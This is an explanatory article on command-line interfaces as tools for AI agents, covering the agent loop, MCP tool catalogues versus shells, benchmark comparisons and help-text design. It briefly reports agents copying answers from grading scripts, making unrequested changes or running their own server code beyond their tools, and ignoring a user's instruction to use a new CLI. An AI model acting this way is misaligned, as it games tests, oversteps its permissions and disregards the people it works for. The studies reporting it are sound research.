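# Command-line interfaces as tools for AI agents: learning commands from help text, previewing with dry runs, and the cost of many turns

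## What happens when a language model runs a command?

A command-line interface (CLI) is a program that takes typed commands and returns its results as text. Programmers use CLIs to search files, publish code and administer servers. They type commands into a shell, such as bash, which reads each line, starts the programs named in it and can join several together. Language models also produce text, so software can pass a model's output to a shell as if someone had typed it. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop where it can take actions and read the results. Coding agents usually act by running shell commands. The main alternative is to give the model a structured list of operations to choose from.

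### The parts of a command

Here is a command that opens a pull request on GitHub, the website where many software projects keep their code. A pull request proposes merging changes from one branch (a parallel version of the code) into another.

```
gh pr create --title "Fix login error" --body "Fixes #123"
```

The program is `gh`, GitHub's command-line client. The subcommand, `pr create`, specifies which of the program's functions to run. `--title` and `--body` are flags, or named options, and the quoted text after each flag is its argument, the value the flag takes. Many flags also have a one-letter form, such as `-t` for `--title`. Other arguments are identified by their position instead of by a flag. For example, `grep -i glass invoices.txt` searches the file `invoices.txt` for the word "glass". The word comes first and the file second, and `-i` makes the search ignore capitalization.

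The shell only splits the line into words and passes them to the program, and each program defines its own flags. With `rm`, which deletes files, `-i` asks for confirmation before each deletion and has nothing to do with capitals. GitHub's manual page *gh pr create* lists 21 flags for the subcommand above. If the user leaves out the title and body, the program stops and asks for them, which is convenient for a person at a keyboard but less so for a script.

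A command that has finished leaves three results:

- **Standard output** (stdout) carries the result proper. Here it is the web address of the new pull request.
- **Standard error** (stderr) is a separate stream of text for warnings, progress reports and error messages.
- The **exit code** is a number. Zero means success and anything else means some kind of failure.

A terminal normally shows standard output and standard error mixed together and does not show the exit code. Programs can use different exit codes for different failures. For example, GitHub's Unix manual page *gh-pr-create* lists 1 for a general error, 2 for a cancelled command and 4 when the user needs to log in.

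These are conventions, and the three results can conflict. Suppose the command also uploads two screenshots and one upload fails. According to GitHub, `gh` still creates the pull request and prints its address to standard output, but exits with a non-zero code. An agent that checked only the code would conclude that nothing had happened and might try again, while one that checked only the address would miss the failed upload. A non-zero code also doesn't always mean that something went wrong, since `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match.

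### Pipes and scripts

Keeping results and messages in separate streams pays off when commands work together. A pipe, written `|`, feeds the standard output of one command into the next:

```
grep -i glass invoices.txt | wc -l
```

`wc -l` counts lines, so the pipeline prints the number of lines that contain "glass". If the file does not exist, `grep` writes an error message to standard error, which `wc` does not count. The two programs work together even though neither contains code written for the other.

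A script is a text file of commands that the shell runs in order, and it can include loops and conditions. One command's exit code can determine whether the next command runs. In `git push && gh pr create --fill`, the shell opens the pull request only if the push, which uploads the code, returns zero. An agent can write a chain like this and have the shell run all of it as a single action.

### The loop around the model

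A language model cannot run anything. The software around it does that, and Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, call this software the scaffolding: it sends the model text, carries out the actions the model asks for and returns the results. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. An engineer at OpenAI, Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, traces what Codex does when a user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project:

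1. The scaffolding assembles a prompt. It contains general instructions, descriptions of the tools on offer, a few facts about the machine (the current directory, the type of shell) and the user's request.
2. The model reads the prompt and replies either with an answer for the user or with a request for an action. Here it asks for the shell tool with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file.
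3. The scaffolding runs the command and collects the output.
4. It adds the model's request and the output to the end of the conversation, and sends the whole conversation to the model again.
5. The loop continues until the model replies with a message for the user and no further action.

The resending in step 4 is necessary because the model retains nothing from one request to the next. When it edits the README, its only record of having read the file is the text in the conversation. The model therefore receives only what the scaffolding passes along, not a view of the terminal. If the scaffolding trims long output or leaves out the exit code, the model has to work without that information.

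A **turn** is one pass through steps 1 to 4, in which the model receives the conversation so far and replies with an action or an answer. Bolin uses the word more broadly, for everything from the user's message to the final answer, which he says could include hundreds of tool calls. The narrower sense is more useful for working out what an agent costs, because each exchange with the model is a separate request.

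Models read and write text in **tokens**, and providers bill by the token. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, and the model represents it as a number that identifies an entry in a fixed vocabulary. The **context window** is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one request, including both the conversation it receives and the reply it writes. Since every command and its output stay in the conversation, a long task can fill the window. Codex handles this through compaction, which replaces the conversation with a much shorter representation once it passes a set threshold.

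**Prompt caching** avoids some of the waste of resending. Each new prompt is the old one with text added at the end, so the provider can reuse its computation for the old part and charge less for it. This works only while the beginning of the prompt stays exactly the same. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the company's models process the tool definitions first, then the system instructions, then the messages. Changing one tool definition therefore normally invalidates the entire cache, even if a long conversation after it is unchanged.

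Caches also expire. Anthropic's default lifetime is five minutes, renewed at each use, while OpenAI's is 30 minutes for GPT-5.6 and later models. With a five-minute lifetime, if an agent waits ten minutes for a test suite to finish, its next request costs the full rate. Caching changes only the price and speed. The cached text still takes up room in the context window, and the conversation still gets longer with every turn.

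### The same operation as a structured call

An agent can pick "create pull request" from a list instead of typing `gh pr create`. Each entry is a **tool schema**, a structured description of one operation that gives its name, purpose and parameters. The full list offered to a model is a **tool catalogue**. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that services use to publish such a catalogue for any compatible agent. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

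Under the Model Context Protocol, a service runs a server, and the scaffolding asks the server for its catalogue with a request named `tools/list`. GitHub (2026) publishes a server of this kind. Its entry for opening a pull request, with most of the parameters cut, looks roughly like this:

```json
{
  "name": "create_pull_request",
  "description": "Open new pull request",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
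    "properties": {
      "title": {"type": "string", "description": "PR title"},
      "draft": {"type": "boolean", "description": "Create as draft PR"}
    },
    "required": ["owner", "repo", "title", "head", "base"]
  }
}
```

The scaffolding places the entry in the prompt along with the rest of the catalogue. To use it, the model replies with the name of the tool and a value for each parameter it needs, and the scaffolding forwards these to the server as a `tools/call` request:

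```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_pull_request",
    "arguments": {
      "owner": "octo-org",
      "repo": "shop",
      "head": "fix-login",
      "base": "main",
      "title": "Fix login error",
      "body": "Fixes #123"
    }
  }
}
```

Written out in full, the shell version carries the same information:

```
gh pr create --repo octo-org/shop --head fix-login --base main \
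  --title "Fix login error" --body "Fixes #123"
```

The first version of this command was much shorter because `gh` fills in the rest. It takes the repository from the shell's current directory and the source branch from the current branch there, and it uses the repository's default branch as the target. The structured call has no current directory, so the schema requires all five values. This takes a few more words, but it prevents a mistake that the short command allows, which is addressing the wrong project when run in the wrong directory.

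Results from Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools also differ from shell output. An MCP result contains the content and a field, `isError`, that marks whether the operation failed and so partly serves the purpose of an exit code. MCP distinguishes two kinds of error. A request for a tool that does not exist produces a protocol error, which a model is less likely to be able to fix. A date in the wrong format produces a tool execution error, which the specification recommends passing to the model so that it can correct the value and retry. A server may also declare the structure of its results in advance. Shell output has whatever layout the program's author chose, though many programs can print structured data on request.

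An agent with a shell also has a catalogue of tools, and the shell is one of them. In Bolin's example, Codex's shell tool has a schema like any other, with `command` as its only required parameter, and is listed alongside a weather service connected over MCP. According to Alier Forment and colleagues, the shell differs from the other tools in where the knowledge of its operations is kept. The request describes each operation of the other tools, but for the shell it describes only the shell itself. The facts that a program named `gh` exists, that it has a subcommand `pr create` and that this subcommand accepts `--title` have to come from the model's training or from something the agent looks up, such as the output of `gh pr create --help`.

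So a catalogue grows with the number of operations it offers, while the shell's entry stays the same size however many programs the machine has. The GitHub server that Alier Forment and colleagues attached to their agents listed 44 tools. Operators can shorten such a list. GitHub sorts its tools into groups, enables five groups by default, and advises enabling only the necessary ones to save context and help the model choose. Whether the catalogue is worth its space is disputed, and published estimates of the extra cost differ by more than a factor of ten.

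The order in which tools are listed also affects caching. Codex's first support for MCP had a bug that listed the tools in an inconsistent order. This changed the beginning of the prompt even though the tools were the same, so the cache missed. The protocol now recommends that servers return their tools in a fixed order, partly to avoid such cache misses.

### Where the conventions come from

The command line is older than the graphical desktop. *The Command Line GUIde* (Kasibatla, Medleri Hiremath and colleagues, 2025) traces it back at least to the time-sharing mainframes of the early 1960s, where users typed on an electric typewriter and the computer typed its results on the paper or showed them on a display. Its weakness has always been that users can't see what they could type next. On Unix and its descendants, the traditional remedy is the manual page, or man page, which comes with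 a command and explains it in plain language. Man pages follow a set layout of name, syntax synopsis, description and options.

Man pages leave out some forms that people commonly use. Kasibatla and colleagues had a language model turn the man pages of 20 common commands into formal grammars, then checked the grammars against NL2Bash, a collection of real commands that other researchers had gathered from the web. For `head`, which prints the first lines of a file, the grammar could parse only 52.9% of the real examples, because the man page did not mention the common form `head -8` for the first eight lines. After the researchers added that form by hand, the figure rose to 97.1%. A model trained on thousands of shell scripts will have learned the form anyway, so the omission affects models that depend on the manual.

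Help text is a shorter form of documentation, which a command prints when the user adds `--help`. It too is a convention that each program's author has to implement. In *Command Line Interface Guidelines*, an open-source guide, Prasad, Firshman and colleagues recommend that `-h` and `--help` work on every subcommand, that help text begin with examples, and that a program suggest the likely correction when the user mistypes something. They reason that authors should design for people first, because people are now often the main users of commands, although Unix commands were originally written for other programs to use. Agents don't fit either group very well, because they are programs that read help text and error messages written for people.

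Alier Forment and colleagues credit the basic agent loop to ReAct, a 2022 method by Shunyu Yao and colleagues in which a model alternates between writing out its reasoning and taking an action, such as searching Wikipedia. In 2023 John Yang and colleagues used a similar loop in InterCode, a benchmark that gave models a bash shell inside an isolated container and let them revise their commands after seeing the output. Many of its bash tasks came from NL2Bash. ReAct and InterCode were both tested with models far weaker than today's.

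Structured calls spread in the same year, when OpenAI let developers supply schemas for a model to fill in, and MCP followed in 2024. Its latest version, announced in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), drops sessions between agent and server, so every request must be self-contained. A server that must keep track of something, such as a shopping basket, returns an identifier, which the model includes in its next call.

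## Why might a text command line suit a language model?

Shells and language models both work in text. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, contrasts this with graphical programs, where an agent has to infer what has happened from the layout of a screen. A shell returns output, errors and exit codes as text the model can read directly. That might explain why a shell suits a model better than a graphical interface does, but not why it would suit a model better than a tool catalogue, since structured calls and their results are also text.

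Developers who prefer the command line to a catalogue use four more specific arguments:

- Reach: a shell can do things that nobody put in a catalogue.
- Composition: an agent can join commands, so that one feeds the next without the model in between.
- Emptiness: the prompt need not describe a command until the agent needs it.
- Familiarity: shells and common commands fill the text that models train on.

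In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) argued that an agent that can run commands should use GitHub's `gh` instead of GitHub's MCP server, because "every frontier LLM knows how to use that tool already" and it uses almost no tokens. Two months later, Peter Steinberger wrote in *Just Talk to It* that "almost all MCPs really should be clis", though he had written five MCP servers himself and still used one for debugging web pages. In *Peekaboo 2.0*, an earlier post about his own screenshot tool, he had also favored command lines because commands can be combined, and he credited the programmer Armin Ronacher with the best statement of that argument. The main evidence on reach comes from a research paper.

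### Reach

Many online services accept requests from other programs through an application programming interface (API). The API often covers far more operations than a catalogue of tools built on top of it, so an agent limited to the catalogue can't use them all. An agent with a shell can request any operation in the API with `curl`, a standard program for making web requests.

In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters on 729 tasks. There were 330 tasks on ServiceNow, where a company's staff report IT faults and order equipment; 192 on GitLab, which hosts code; and 207 on ERPNext, which handles accounts, stock and staff records. The researchers all work at ServiceNow.

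They compared three kinds of agent, each running on the same four models. Catalogue agents had an open-source MCP server for the platform. Browser agents clicked and typed their way through its web pages. Terminal agents had a shell, a place to store files and login details for the API. None of them had documentation. After each task a program checked whether the platform held the right records or, if the task was a question, whether the answer was correct. The table gives the share of tasks completed and the average cost per task:

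| Model | Catalogue | Browser | Terminal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

Terminal agents beat catalogue agents by 35 to 40 percentage points with every model. They did about as well as browser agents, except with Gemini, but the browser agents cost two to eight times as much. The paper describes catalogue agents as the cheapest throughout, although by its own averages terminal agents cost slightly less with GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Two smaller models with downloadable weights, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, also did best with a terminal, scoring 46.1% and 54.5%.

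Most of these figures come from single runs. Where the researchers repeated a run three times, the success rate had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.2 points, so chance variation could explain a one-point gap to the browser agents but not the gap to the catalogue agents. An agent with a high average can also be very inconsistent. Each type of ServiceNow task had ten variants with different records and values, and the terminal agent with Opus 4.6 got all ten right for only 40.6% of types.

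The terminal agents rarely used a CLI made for the platform. With Sonnet 4.6, 97.3% of their calls on ServiceNow were `curl` commands. The study is therefore good evidence for giving an agent a shell and an API, but it provides little evidence about platform-specific CLIs like `gh`.

### Why the catalogue agents failed

One task was to order an iPad Pro through ServiceNow. The catalogue agent found the item but had no tool for ordering it, so it filed a support ticket instead and failed the task. The terminal agent made quoting mistakes and sent requests to addresses that didn't exist, then corrected both and placed the order.

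Gaps like this were common. The ServiceNow catalogue had no tools for placing orders, reading dashboard charts or handling several kinds of record, which made 210 of the 330 tasks impossible. GitLab's server included tools for milestones, but they were off by default. The researchers left them off and did not extend any of the servers because they wanted to know how ready-made servers perform.

The number of tools was a poor predictor of success. ServiceNow's server had 83 tools, and its agents completed 11.5% to 18.5% of tasks, depending on the model. ERPNext's had seven, and its agents completed 55.6% to 68.9%. ServiceNow has separate tools for creating records such as incidents, users and change requests, whereas one ERPNext tool creates a record of any type. The platforms and tasks also differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. GitLab's server had 81 tools, and its agents completed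 45% to 49% of tasks. The browser agents also worked through an MCP server, with 21 general actions such as typing and taking screenshots, which is another reason not to blame MCP.

Two follow-up experiments separate the possible causes. In one, Bechard and colleagues kept only the 444 tasks of types that all three kinds of agent could in principle do. With Sonnet 4.6, the catalogue agent rose from 32.9% to 51.6%, while the terminal agent stayed at 72.7%. Missing operations accounted for about half of the gap, and roughly the same was true of the other three models. Bechard and colleagues attribute the rest to tools that accept too few parameters. A tool for creating incidents may accept only a few fields when the API behind it accepts dozens, and an agent that needs one of the others cannot complete the task.

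The other experiment replaced the whole catalogue with one structured tool, `api_call`. It takes a method (such as "get" or "post"), an address, a query and a body, adds the login details and sends the request to the platform's API. The agent had no shell and no files. With Sonnet 4.6, this agent completed 73.5% of all 729 tasks at $0.15 each, against 72.7% at $0.56 for the terminal agent. With Opus 4.6, it completed 79.2% at $0.25, against 78.7% at $1.22. The success rates are too close to separate, but the terminal agent cost roughly four to five times as much per task.

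So the terminal agents did better mainly because they could use the API without restriction, and a catalogue can also allow this if its tools are general enough. The authors still recommend the terminal, for advantages their tasks hardly tested. An agent with a terminal can save a large result to a file instead of reading all of it, update dozens of records in one loop, and handle things like file uploads that don't fit the simple request format. It can also work on a new platform without a new tool.

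Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, ran a similar comparison with newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They designed a catalogue of 60 tools for 174 tasks at a simulated software company, so it should have had fewer gaps. Agents with only bash still scored 67% to 69%, counting partial credit, against 45% for agents with only the catalogue. On 480 tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law, bash led by only 5 to 7 points. Much of that work involves judging documents, where a wider choice of actions helps less. Giving the bash agents the catalogue as well produced no detectable gain on either set.

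### Where reach runs out, and where it goes too far

A shell can reach only what a service exposes to programs. ServiceNow, for example, lets an administrator act as another user, which it calls impersonation. The terminal agents failed all ten impersonation tasks. They found what looked like the right address and got a success code, but nothing changed because the feature depends on cookies held by the browser. The browser agents passed 95% of their attempts with a couple of clicks. ServiceNow's drag-and-drop workflow editor has no public API equivalent.

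Other services have an API but no CLI. An agent can still use `curl`, but it has to assemble each request itself. Alternatively, someone can write a CLI. Poehnelt wrote one for Google Workspace, designed for agents from the start, and describes it in *You Need to Rewrite Your CLI for AI Agents*. Companies have a growing reason to do the same. *CLI statt API* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the hosting company Cloudflare attributes 48% of the use of its Wrangler CLI to agents, up from a quarter in March. Cloudflare doesn't explain how it tells agents from people.

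Broad access also lets an agent do things nobody wanted. While developing their test, Mak and colleagues noticed agents with a shell copying answers from the grading scripts in the benchmark's public repository. Some agents read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of asking the coworkers questions. The researchers blocked access to the repository and encrypted the files before the runs they report.

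Bechard and colleagues checked their records for changes that nobody had asked for. On tasks that only required information, terminal agents tried to change something in 9 of 465 cases and catalogue agents in 2 of 466. One task asked for the token of a private news feed, and agents using three of the four models tried to replace the token instead of reading it. These numbers are small and come from simple tasks that each involved one platform.

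A narrow catalogue did not entirely prevent such actions. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the catalogue agent used a script-creation tool to run its own code on the server and fetch data that no other tool offered. Bechard and colleagues conclude that operators should restrict the account the agent logs in with. A list of permitted commands achieves little if it includes `curl`, because the agent can then reach the whole API again. They did not test this advice. Mak and colleagues recommend bash where an operator can isolate it, and a fixed catalogue where security or compliance rules require one. Bin and colleagues include staying within permissions among the skills a competent terminal agent needs.

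### Composition

Suppose an agent has to find out how many of 500 support tickets mention a printer. With ordinary tool calls, the text of all 500 tickets enters the conversation and the model has to count the matches. With a pipe, the shell filters and counts the tickets, and the model receives only the total. Cornelißen reports the programmer Mario Zechner's argument that the central problem with MCP is that every result has to pass through the model's context before the agent can save it or combine it with another. Steinberger adds that once a command works, a program can run it hundreds of times without involving the model again.

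When Mak and colleagues gave agents only bash, 94% to 97% of calls combined commands or had some other structure, such as a loop or a multi-line script. At the simulated software company, the median call contained four commands.

It's less clear that joining operations makes agents more successful. Mak and colleagues also tested programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a short program that can chain and loop over the tools in the catalogue. The model has no shell, so it can combine operations without gaining the shell's wider access. Compared with calling the same tools one at a time, this raised scores by 3.5 points at the software company (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 6.2). On the professional tasks, scores fell by 1.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Bash alone scored higher than programmatic tool calling on both, by 21.2 points at the software company and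 7.7 points on the professional tasks.

Composition by itself therefore seems to do little to improve success on these tasks, though it does save tokens. This conclusion is tentative because at the software company only 65% of the programmatic calls succeeded, compared with 92% of the bash calls. The researchers suspect that models have trouble handling errors in a program they have already submitted. A better implementation, or a model with more practice at programmatic calling, might do better. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offer programmatic tool calling, so developers can get composition without providing a shell.

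### Emptiness

A tool catalogue takes up space in the prompt before the work starts. Willison cites an estimate by another programmer, Geoffrey Huntley, that the 93 tools in GitHub's MCP server took up 55,000 tokens, nearly a third of a usable context window of about 176,000. Steinberger put the same server at 23,000 tokens in October 2025, down from almost 50,000 at its launch. For two servers that control a browser, Zechner counted 13,700 tokens for 21 tools and 18,000 for 26. Steinberger's figures come without a tool count, but the others all work out to roughly 600 to 700 tokens per tool.

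Most tools go unused in most tasks. In *Why I'm building my own CLIs for agents*, Alderson gives the example of Linear, a system for tracking software tasks. His agents usually only need to create, read and update issues, but occasionally they have to add a label or an attachment. Switching the tool catalogue off between uses doesn't solve this, because then the agent can't tell that the tools exist.

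The same difficulty applies to a CLI. An agent won't look up an unfamiliar program unprompted, so Alderson put a few lines about his Linear CLI in the standing instructions file that the agent reads at the start. Alier Forment and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as a short list of tools plus one line of prompt noting that programs such as `git` and `gh` are installed. This still takes some text, but much less than a full catalogue.

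The model still has to read a description of any program it doesn't know. Steinberger says he doesn't bother to explain his own CLIs, because the agent guesses a command, gets it wrong, and is shown the help menu. He says this carries no "context tax", but the help menu stays in the conversation and the wrong guess uses up a turn. A CLI saves the most context when the agent needs few of the available tools or already knows the command.

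Bechard and colleagues did not set out to test the idea that calls are cheaper when the prompt contains fewer tool definitions, but their figures fit it. For Sonnet 4.6, dividing the average cost of a task by the average number of calls gives the catalogue agent about 18 cents a call on ServiceNow, where it had 83 tools, about 12 cents on GitLab, where it had 81, and about 2.5 cents on ERPNext, where it had seven. The terminal agent's calls cost between 3 and 7 cents on all three platforms. Tool definitions are probably not the whole explanation, because on some ServiceNow and GitLab tasks no tool returned the requested information, and the catalogue agent spent heavily on calls that could not answer the question. The cheapest agent had a single `api_call` tool, so a short prompt is also possible without a shell.

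### Familiarity

Willison's remark about `gh` plausibly applies to any program that has been popular for years. A separate experiment by Bechard and colleagues offers some indirect support. They let the terminal agent save notes for later tasks, and it wrote 25 files about ERPNext, 11 about ServiceNow and only two about GitLab. The notes mostly recorded field names and accepted values that the agent had found by trial and error. The researchers infer that the model already knew GitLab's widely used API. The notes also raised the success rate least on GitLab, by 1.6 points, compared with 3.4 on ServiceNow and 5.3 on ERPNext.

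Partial knowledge becomes a problem with obscure programs. *KaliBench* (2026) tests models on the specialist tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing. Models often got the options wrong. They invented long options for programs that have only short ones, confused singular and plural names, and used flags for values that the program identifies by position. Each would be a reasonable guess from how other commands work. Supplying the tool's documentation improved results the most, mainly because the models then chose better arguments.

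An agent can apply general command-line conventions to an unfamiliar program when it can check them. Waldek Mastykarz invented a program called `podctl` for Microsoft's *Don't rewrite your CLI for agents* (2026) and asked five models to set up two linked web services with it. No model could have seen `podctl` in training, and the command needed more than 30 values. Using ordinary flags and the program's help text, all five models succeeded in all five of their runs.

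A second version of `podctl` took the same values as one block of JSON, the notation that tool schemas use. The two smaller models then succeeded in only two and three runs out of five, and every model cost at least four times as much. Much of the trouble came from quotation marks, which have different functions in JSON and the shell. The tests ran in PowerShell, the usual shell on Windows. When Mastykarz repeated one of them in bash, the JSON version cost 1.5 times as much as the flags instead of nine times. The agents in Bechard and colleagues' study had the same problem, and in their saved notes they repeatedly warned against typing JSON directly into a command, so familiarity with the shell evidently doesn't extend to all of its quoting rules.

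Familiarity with an old command can also keep an agent from using a newer one. Microsoft is replacing the generator that creates new projects for SharePoint, its system for company websites, and tested whether agents would adopt the replacement. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) reports that an agent ignored the new CLI and typed the old command from memory. When the testers told it to use the new one, it interpreted this as imprecise wording and used the old one anyway. The article does not report how often this happened. It attributes the behavior to ten years of tutorials about the old tool and to the new tool's name, "SPFx CLI", which could describe either one. It recommends that developers put the new command in the agent's instructions and explicitly forbid the old one.

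## How does an agent learn a command it has never seen?

An agent can usually learn a new command by reading its help text. MemNexus' *What AI Agents Actually Do When They Use Your CLI* (2026) describes an informal test of `mx`, a program that stores an agent's notes. When the testers asked GitHub's Copilot to list recent memories, it ran `mx memories --help`, then `mx memories list --help`, then `mx memories list --limit 10`, using each help page to work out the next command.

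The usual name for this is **progressive discovery**: the agent learns a tool in steps and fetches each description only when it needs it.

### A worked example

The program in this example, `hothouse`, does not exist. It controls an imaginary greenhouse and has twelve subcommands. A user wants the tomatoes watered for 15 minutes at six tomorrow morning, June 12. The agent has a shell, and its instructions mention `hothouse` by name but don't explain it. So it begins with the top-level help:

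```
$ hothouse --help
Usage: hothouse <command> [options]

Commands:
  beds      List the beds and what grows in each
  water     Water one bed, now or at a set time
  mist      Spray fine mist to raise the humidity
  feed      Add fertilizer to the next watering
  heat      Set the target temperature
  vents     Open or close the roof vents
  shade     Open or close the shade screens
  lights    Set the hours of the grow lights
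  sensors   Show current readings
  jobs      List or cancel scheduled jobs
  log       Show past activity
  login     Connect to a greenhouse

Run 'hothouse <command> --help' for details.
```

Both `water` and `mist` put water on plants, but the user wants to water the tomatoes, not raise the humidity. The agent chooses `water` and follows the last line to the next page:

```
$ hothouse water --help
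Usage: hothouse water <bed> --minutes <n> [options]

Water one bed, now or at a set time.

  <bed>            Bed code (run 'hothouse beds' to list them)
  --minutes <n>    Watering time, 1 to 60 (required)
  --at <time>      When to start (default: now)
  --flow <level>   low, medium or high (default: medium)
```

The user said "tomatoes" and the program wants a bed code, so the agent looks it up:

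```
$ hothouse beds
CODE   PLANTED WITH
A1     basil
B4     tomatoes
C2     cucumbers
```

The agent now has everything except the format of the start time, which the help page leaves out. It guesses, and the program rejects the guess:

```
$ hothouse water B4 --minutes 15 --at 06:00
error: invalid value '06:00' for --at
expected YYYY-MM-DDTHH:MM, for example 2026-06-12T06:00
```

The error message contains the missing format, and the second attempt works:

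```
$ hothouse water B4 --minutes 15 --at 2026-06-12T06:00
Scheduled job 318: bed B4, 15 minutes, medium flow, 2026-06-12 06:00
```

This took five commands, each in its own turn. The agent loaded only one of the twelve detailed help pages into the conversation. With a catalogue, all twelve schemas would have been in the prompt. The agent could then have finished in two calls, one to list the beds and one to water, if the schema for `water` gave the time format.

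### What the help text has to supply

Each step in the example relied on a particular item in the text before it, and the one failure happened because an item was missing.

| Item | In the example | What the agent does without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A one-line purpose for each subcommand | `mist` raises the humidity | Chooses by name alone, or opens several pages |
| Required and optional flags | `--minutes` is required, `--flow` has a default | Omits something necessary, or sets something the user never mentioned |
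| Allowed values | low, medium or high | Tries `--flow 50%` |
| A runnable example | Missing | Guesses the time format |
| Where to look next | "run 'hothouse beds'" | Types `tomatoes` as the bed code |

Several published style guides recommend much the same contents for help text. PatternFly's *Command-line interface handbook* calls for a plain description, a usage line, at least one realistic example, and for each flag its type, its default and whether it is optional. Fuchsia's *CLI tool help requirements*, written for a Google operating system, adds notes and error codes where needed. ACLI's *Progressive Discovery*, a specification aimed at agents, sets the order of the sections so that every page has the same layout. These recommendations are based on judgment, and none of the documents reports a test of whether agents do better when help text follows them.

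Willison has built small command-line tools for his own coding agents and tells the agents to run `--help`. He finds this works particularly well when the help text includes usage examples. One reason may be that an example shows the order of the arguments, the quoting and the format of each value together. If the help page for `water` had ended with `hothouse water A1 --minutes 20 --at 2026-07-01T06:00`, the agent would probably have got the time right on the first attempt.

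Optional flags probably deserve the most care. In *KaliBench*, errors built up as models assembled a command, particularly in optional arguments. Giving the models information about the tool narrowed the gap between their overall scores, but they still differed substantially in how often they got the whole command exactly right. A tool's difficulty depended more on the complexity of its interface than on the model using it.

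An agent that leaves out a required flag can get stuck if the program prompts for the value instead of reporting an error. MemNexus saw this when Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, tried to create a memory without specifying the conversation it belonged to. The program prompted for a conversation ID, and Kiro hung because it had no way to answer. *CLI for agents*, skills.sh's instructions for people who build command-line programs, recommends making every input available as a flag and using prompts only as a fallback.

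Help text can point an agent to the next place to look in just a few words. The `mx` program from MemNexus has two similar subcommands, `recap` and `digest`. At first, Copilot could tell them apart only by searching a separate help page written for agents. MemNexus then added "see also: digest" to the description of `recap`, and "see also: recap" to the description of `digest`. In the second round of testing, both Copilot and Kiro worked out the difference from the ordinary help. The evidence is thin, because MemNexus tried only three agents on about six kinds of task and published no success rates.

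A list of commands helps only if the agent looks up what they do. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) describes one run in which an agent saw a command named `solution` in a list and moved on without checking what it did.

### One missing unit

The missing time format cost the agent one turn. A missing unit can do more damage. Suppose the flag for the watering time had looked like this:

```
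  --time <n>       How long to water (required)
```

The agent has to guess the unit, and since the user asked for 15 minutes, it types `--time 15`. If the program counts in seconds, the tomatoes get 15 seconds of water. The program still prints a job number and returns exit code zero, so nothing in the result gives the agent a reason to try again. This is a **silent failure**, a call that the program accepts without error but that does not do what the user asked.

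This is easy to prevent. The developer can name the flag `--minutes` or require values like `15m`. A stated range of 30 to 3,600 would strongly suggest seconds, and the program would also reject 15. If the program prints the unit in its confirmation, as `hothouse` does above, an attentive agent may notice the mistake afterwards.

`podctl`, the invented program in Microsoft's test, is inconsistent in this way. Its flag for the time between health checks takes a value with a unit, `10s`, but `--rollout-canary-pause` takes a bare `300`. The corresponding field in the JSON version is `canaryPauseSec`, which includes the unit. The bare number did no harm in the test, but an agent that had to set a five-minute pause would need to find the unit somewhere else.

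Structured calls have the same problem. A tool schema can require `time` to be a whole number, but 15 meets that requirement in any unit, so the parameter's name or description still has to include the unit.

### Commands that print their own schema

A program can also describe itself in a form meant for other software. If `hothouse` had a `schema` command, `hothouse schema water` might print this:

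```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "bed": {"type": "string", "description": "Bed code"},
    "minutes": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 60},
    "at": {"type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DDTHH:MM"},
    "flow": {"enum": ["low", "medium", "high"]}
  },
  "required": ["bed", "minutes"]
}
```

The agent could then send all the values together, as `hothouse water --json '{"bed": "B4", "minutes": 15}'`. The schema is like an entry in a tool catalogue, but the agent fetches it for a single operation, and only when it needs to use that operation.

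The Google Workspace CLI (`gws`), the program that Poehnelt built, works like this. It covers Gmail, Drive, Calendar and Google's other office services. Its developers did not write its basic commands by hand. Google Workspace CLI's *Dynamic discovery* explains what happens when someone types `gws drive files list`:

1. The program reads the first word, `drive`, and downloads Google's machine-readable description of the Drive API. If it has a copy less than 24 hours old, it uses that.
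2. It turns the description into commands. Each group of operations, such as `files`, and each operation, such as `list`, becomes a subcommand with its own help text.
3. It checks the rest of the typed line against those commands, logs in and sends the request.

When Google adds an operation to the API, `gws` gains a command for it within about a day, without a new release. If `gws` has no recent copy of the API's description, it needs a network connection and takes 100 to 300 milliseconds longer. The command `gws schema drive.files.list` prints the operation's parameters, the structure of the request and the response, and the permissions it needs. The agent then passes parameter values as JSON, for example `--params '{"pageSize": 10}'`.

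Poehnelt gives three main reasons for this design. First, flags are flat, while many API requests are nested. In his example, a command that creates a spreadsheet with one sheet needs ten flags, including `--sheet-title` and `--row-count`. Adding a second sheet with a different number of rows would require a convention for matching flags to sheets, whereas JSON can hold a list of sheets. Second, he argues that passing JSON straight to the API avoids a translation layer that can lose fields. Third, a schema printed on demand is current, while documentation pasted into a prompt uses up tokens and goes out of date when the API changes.

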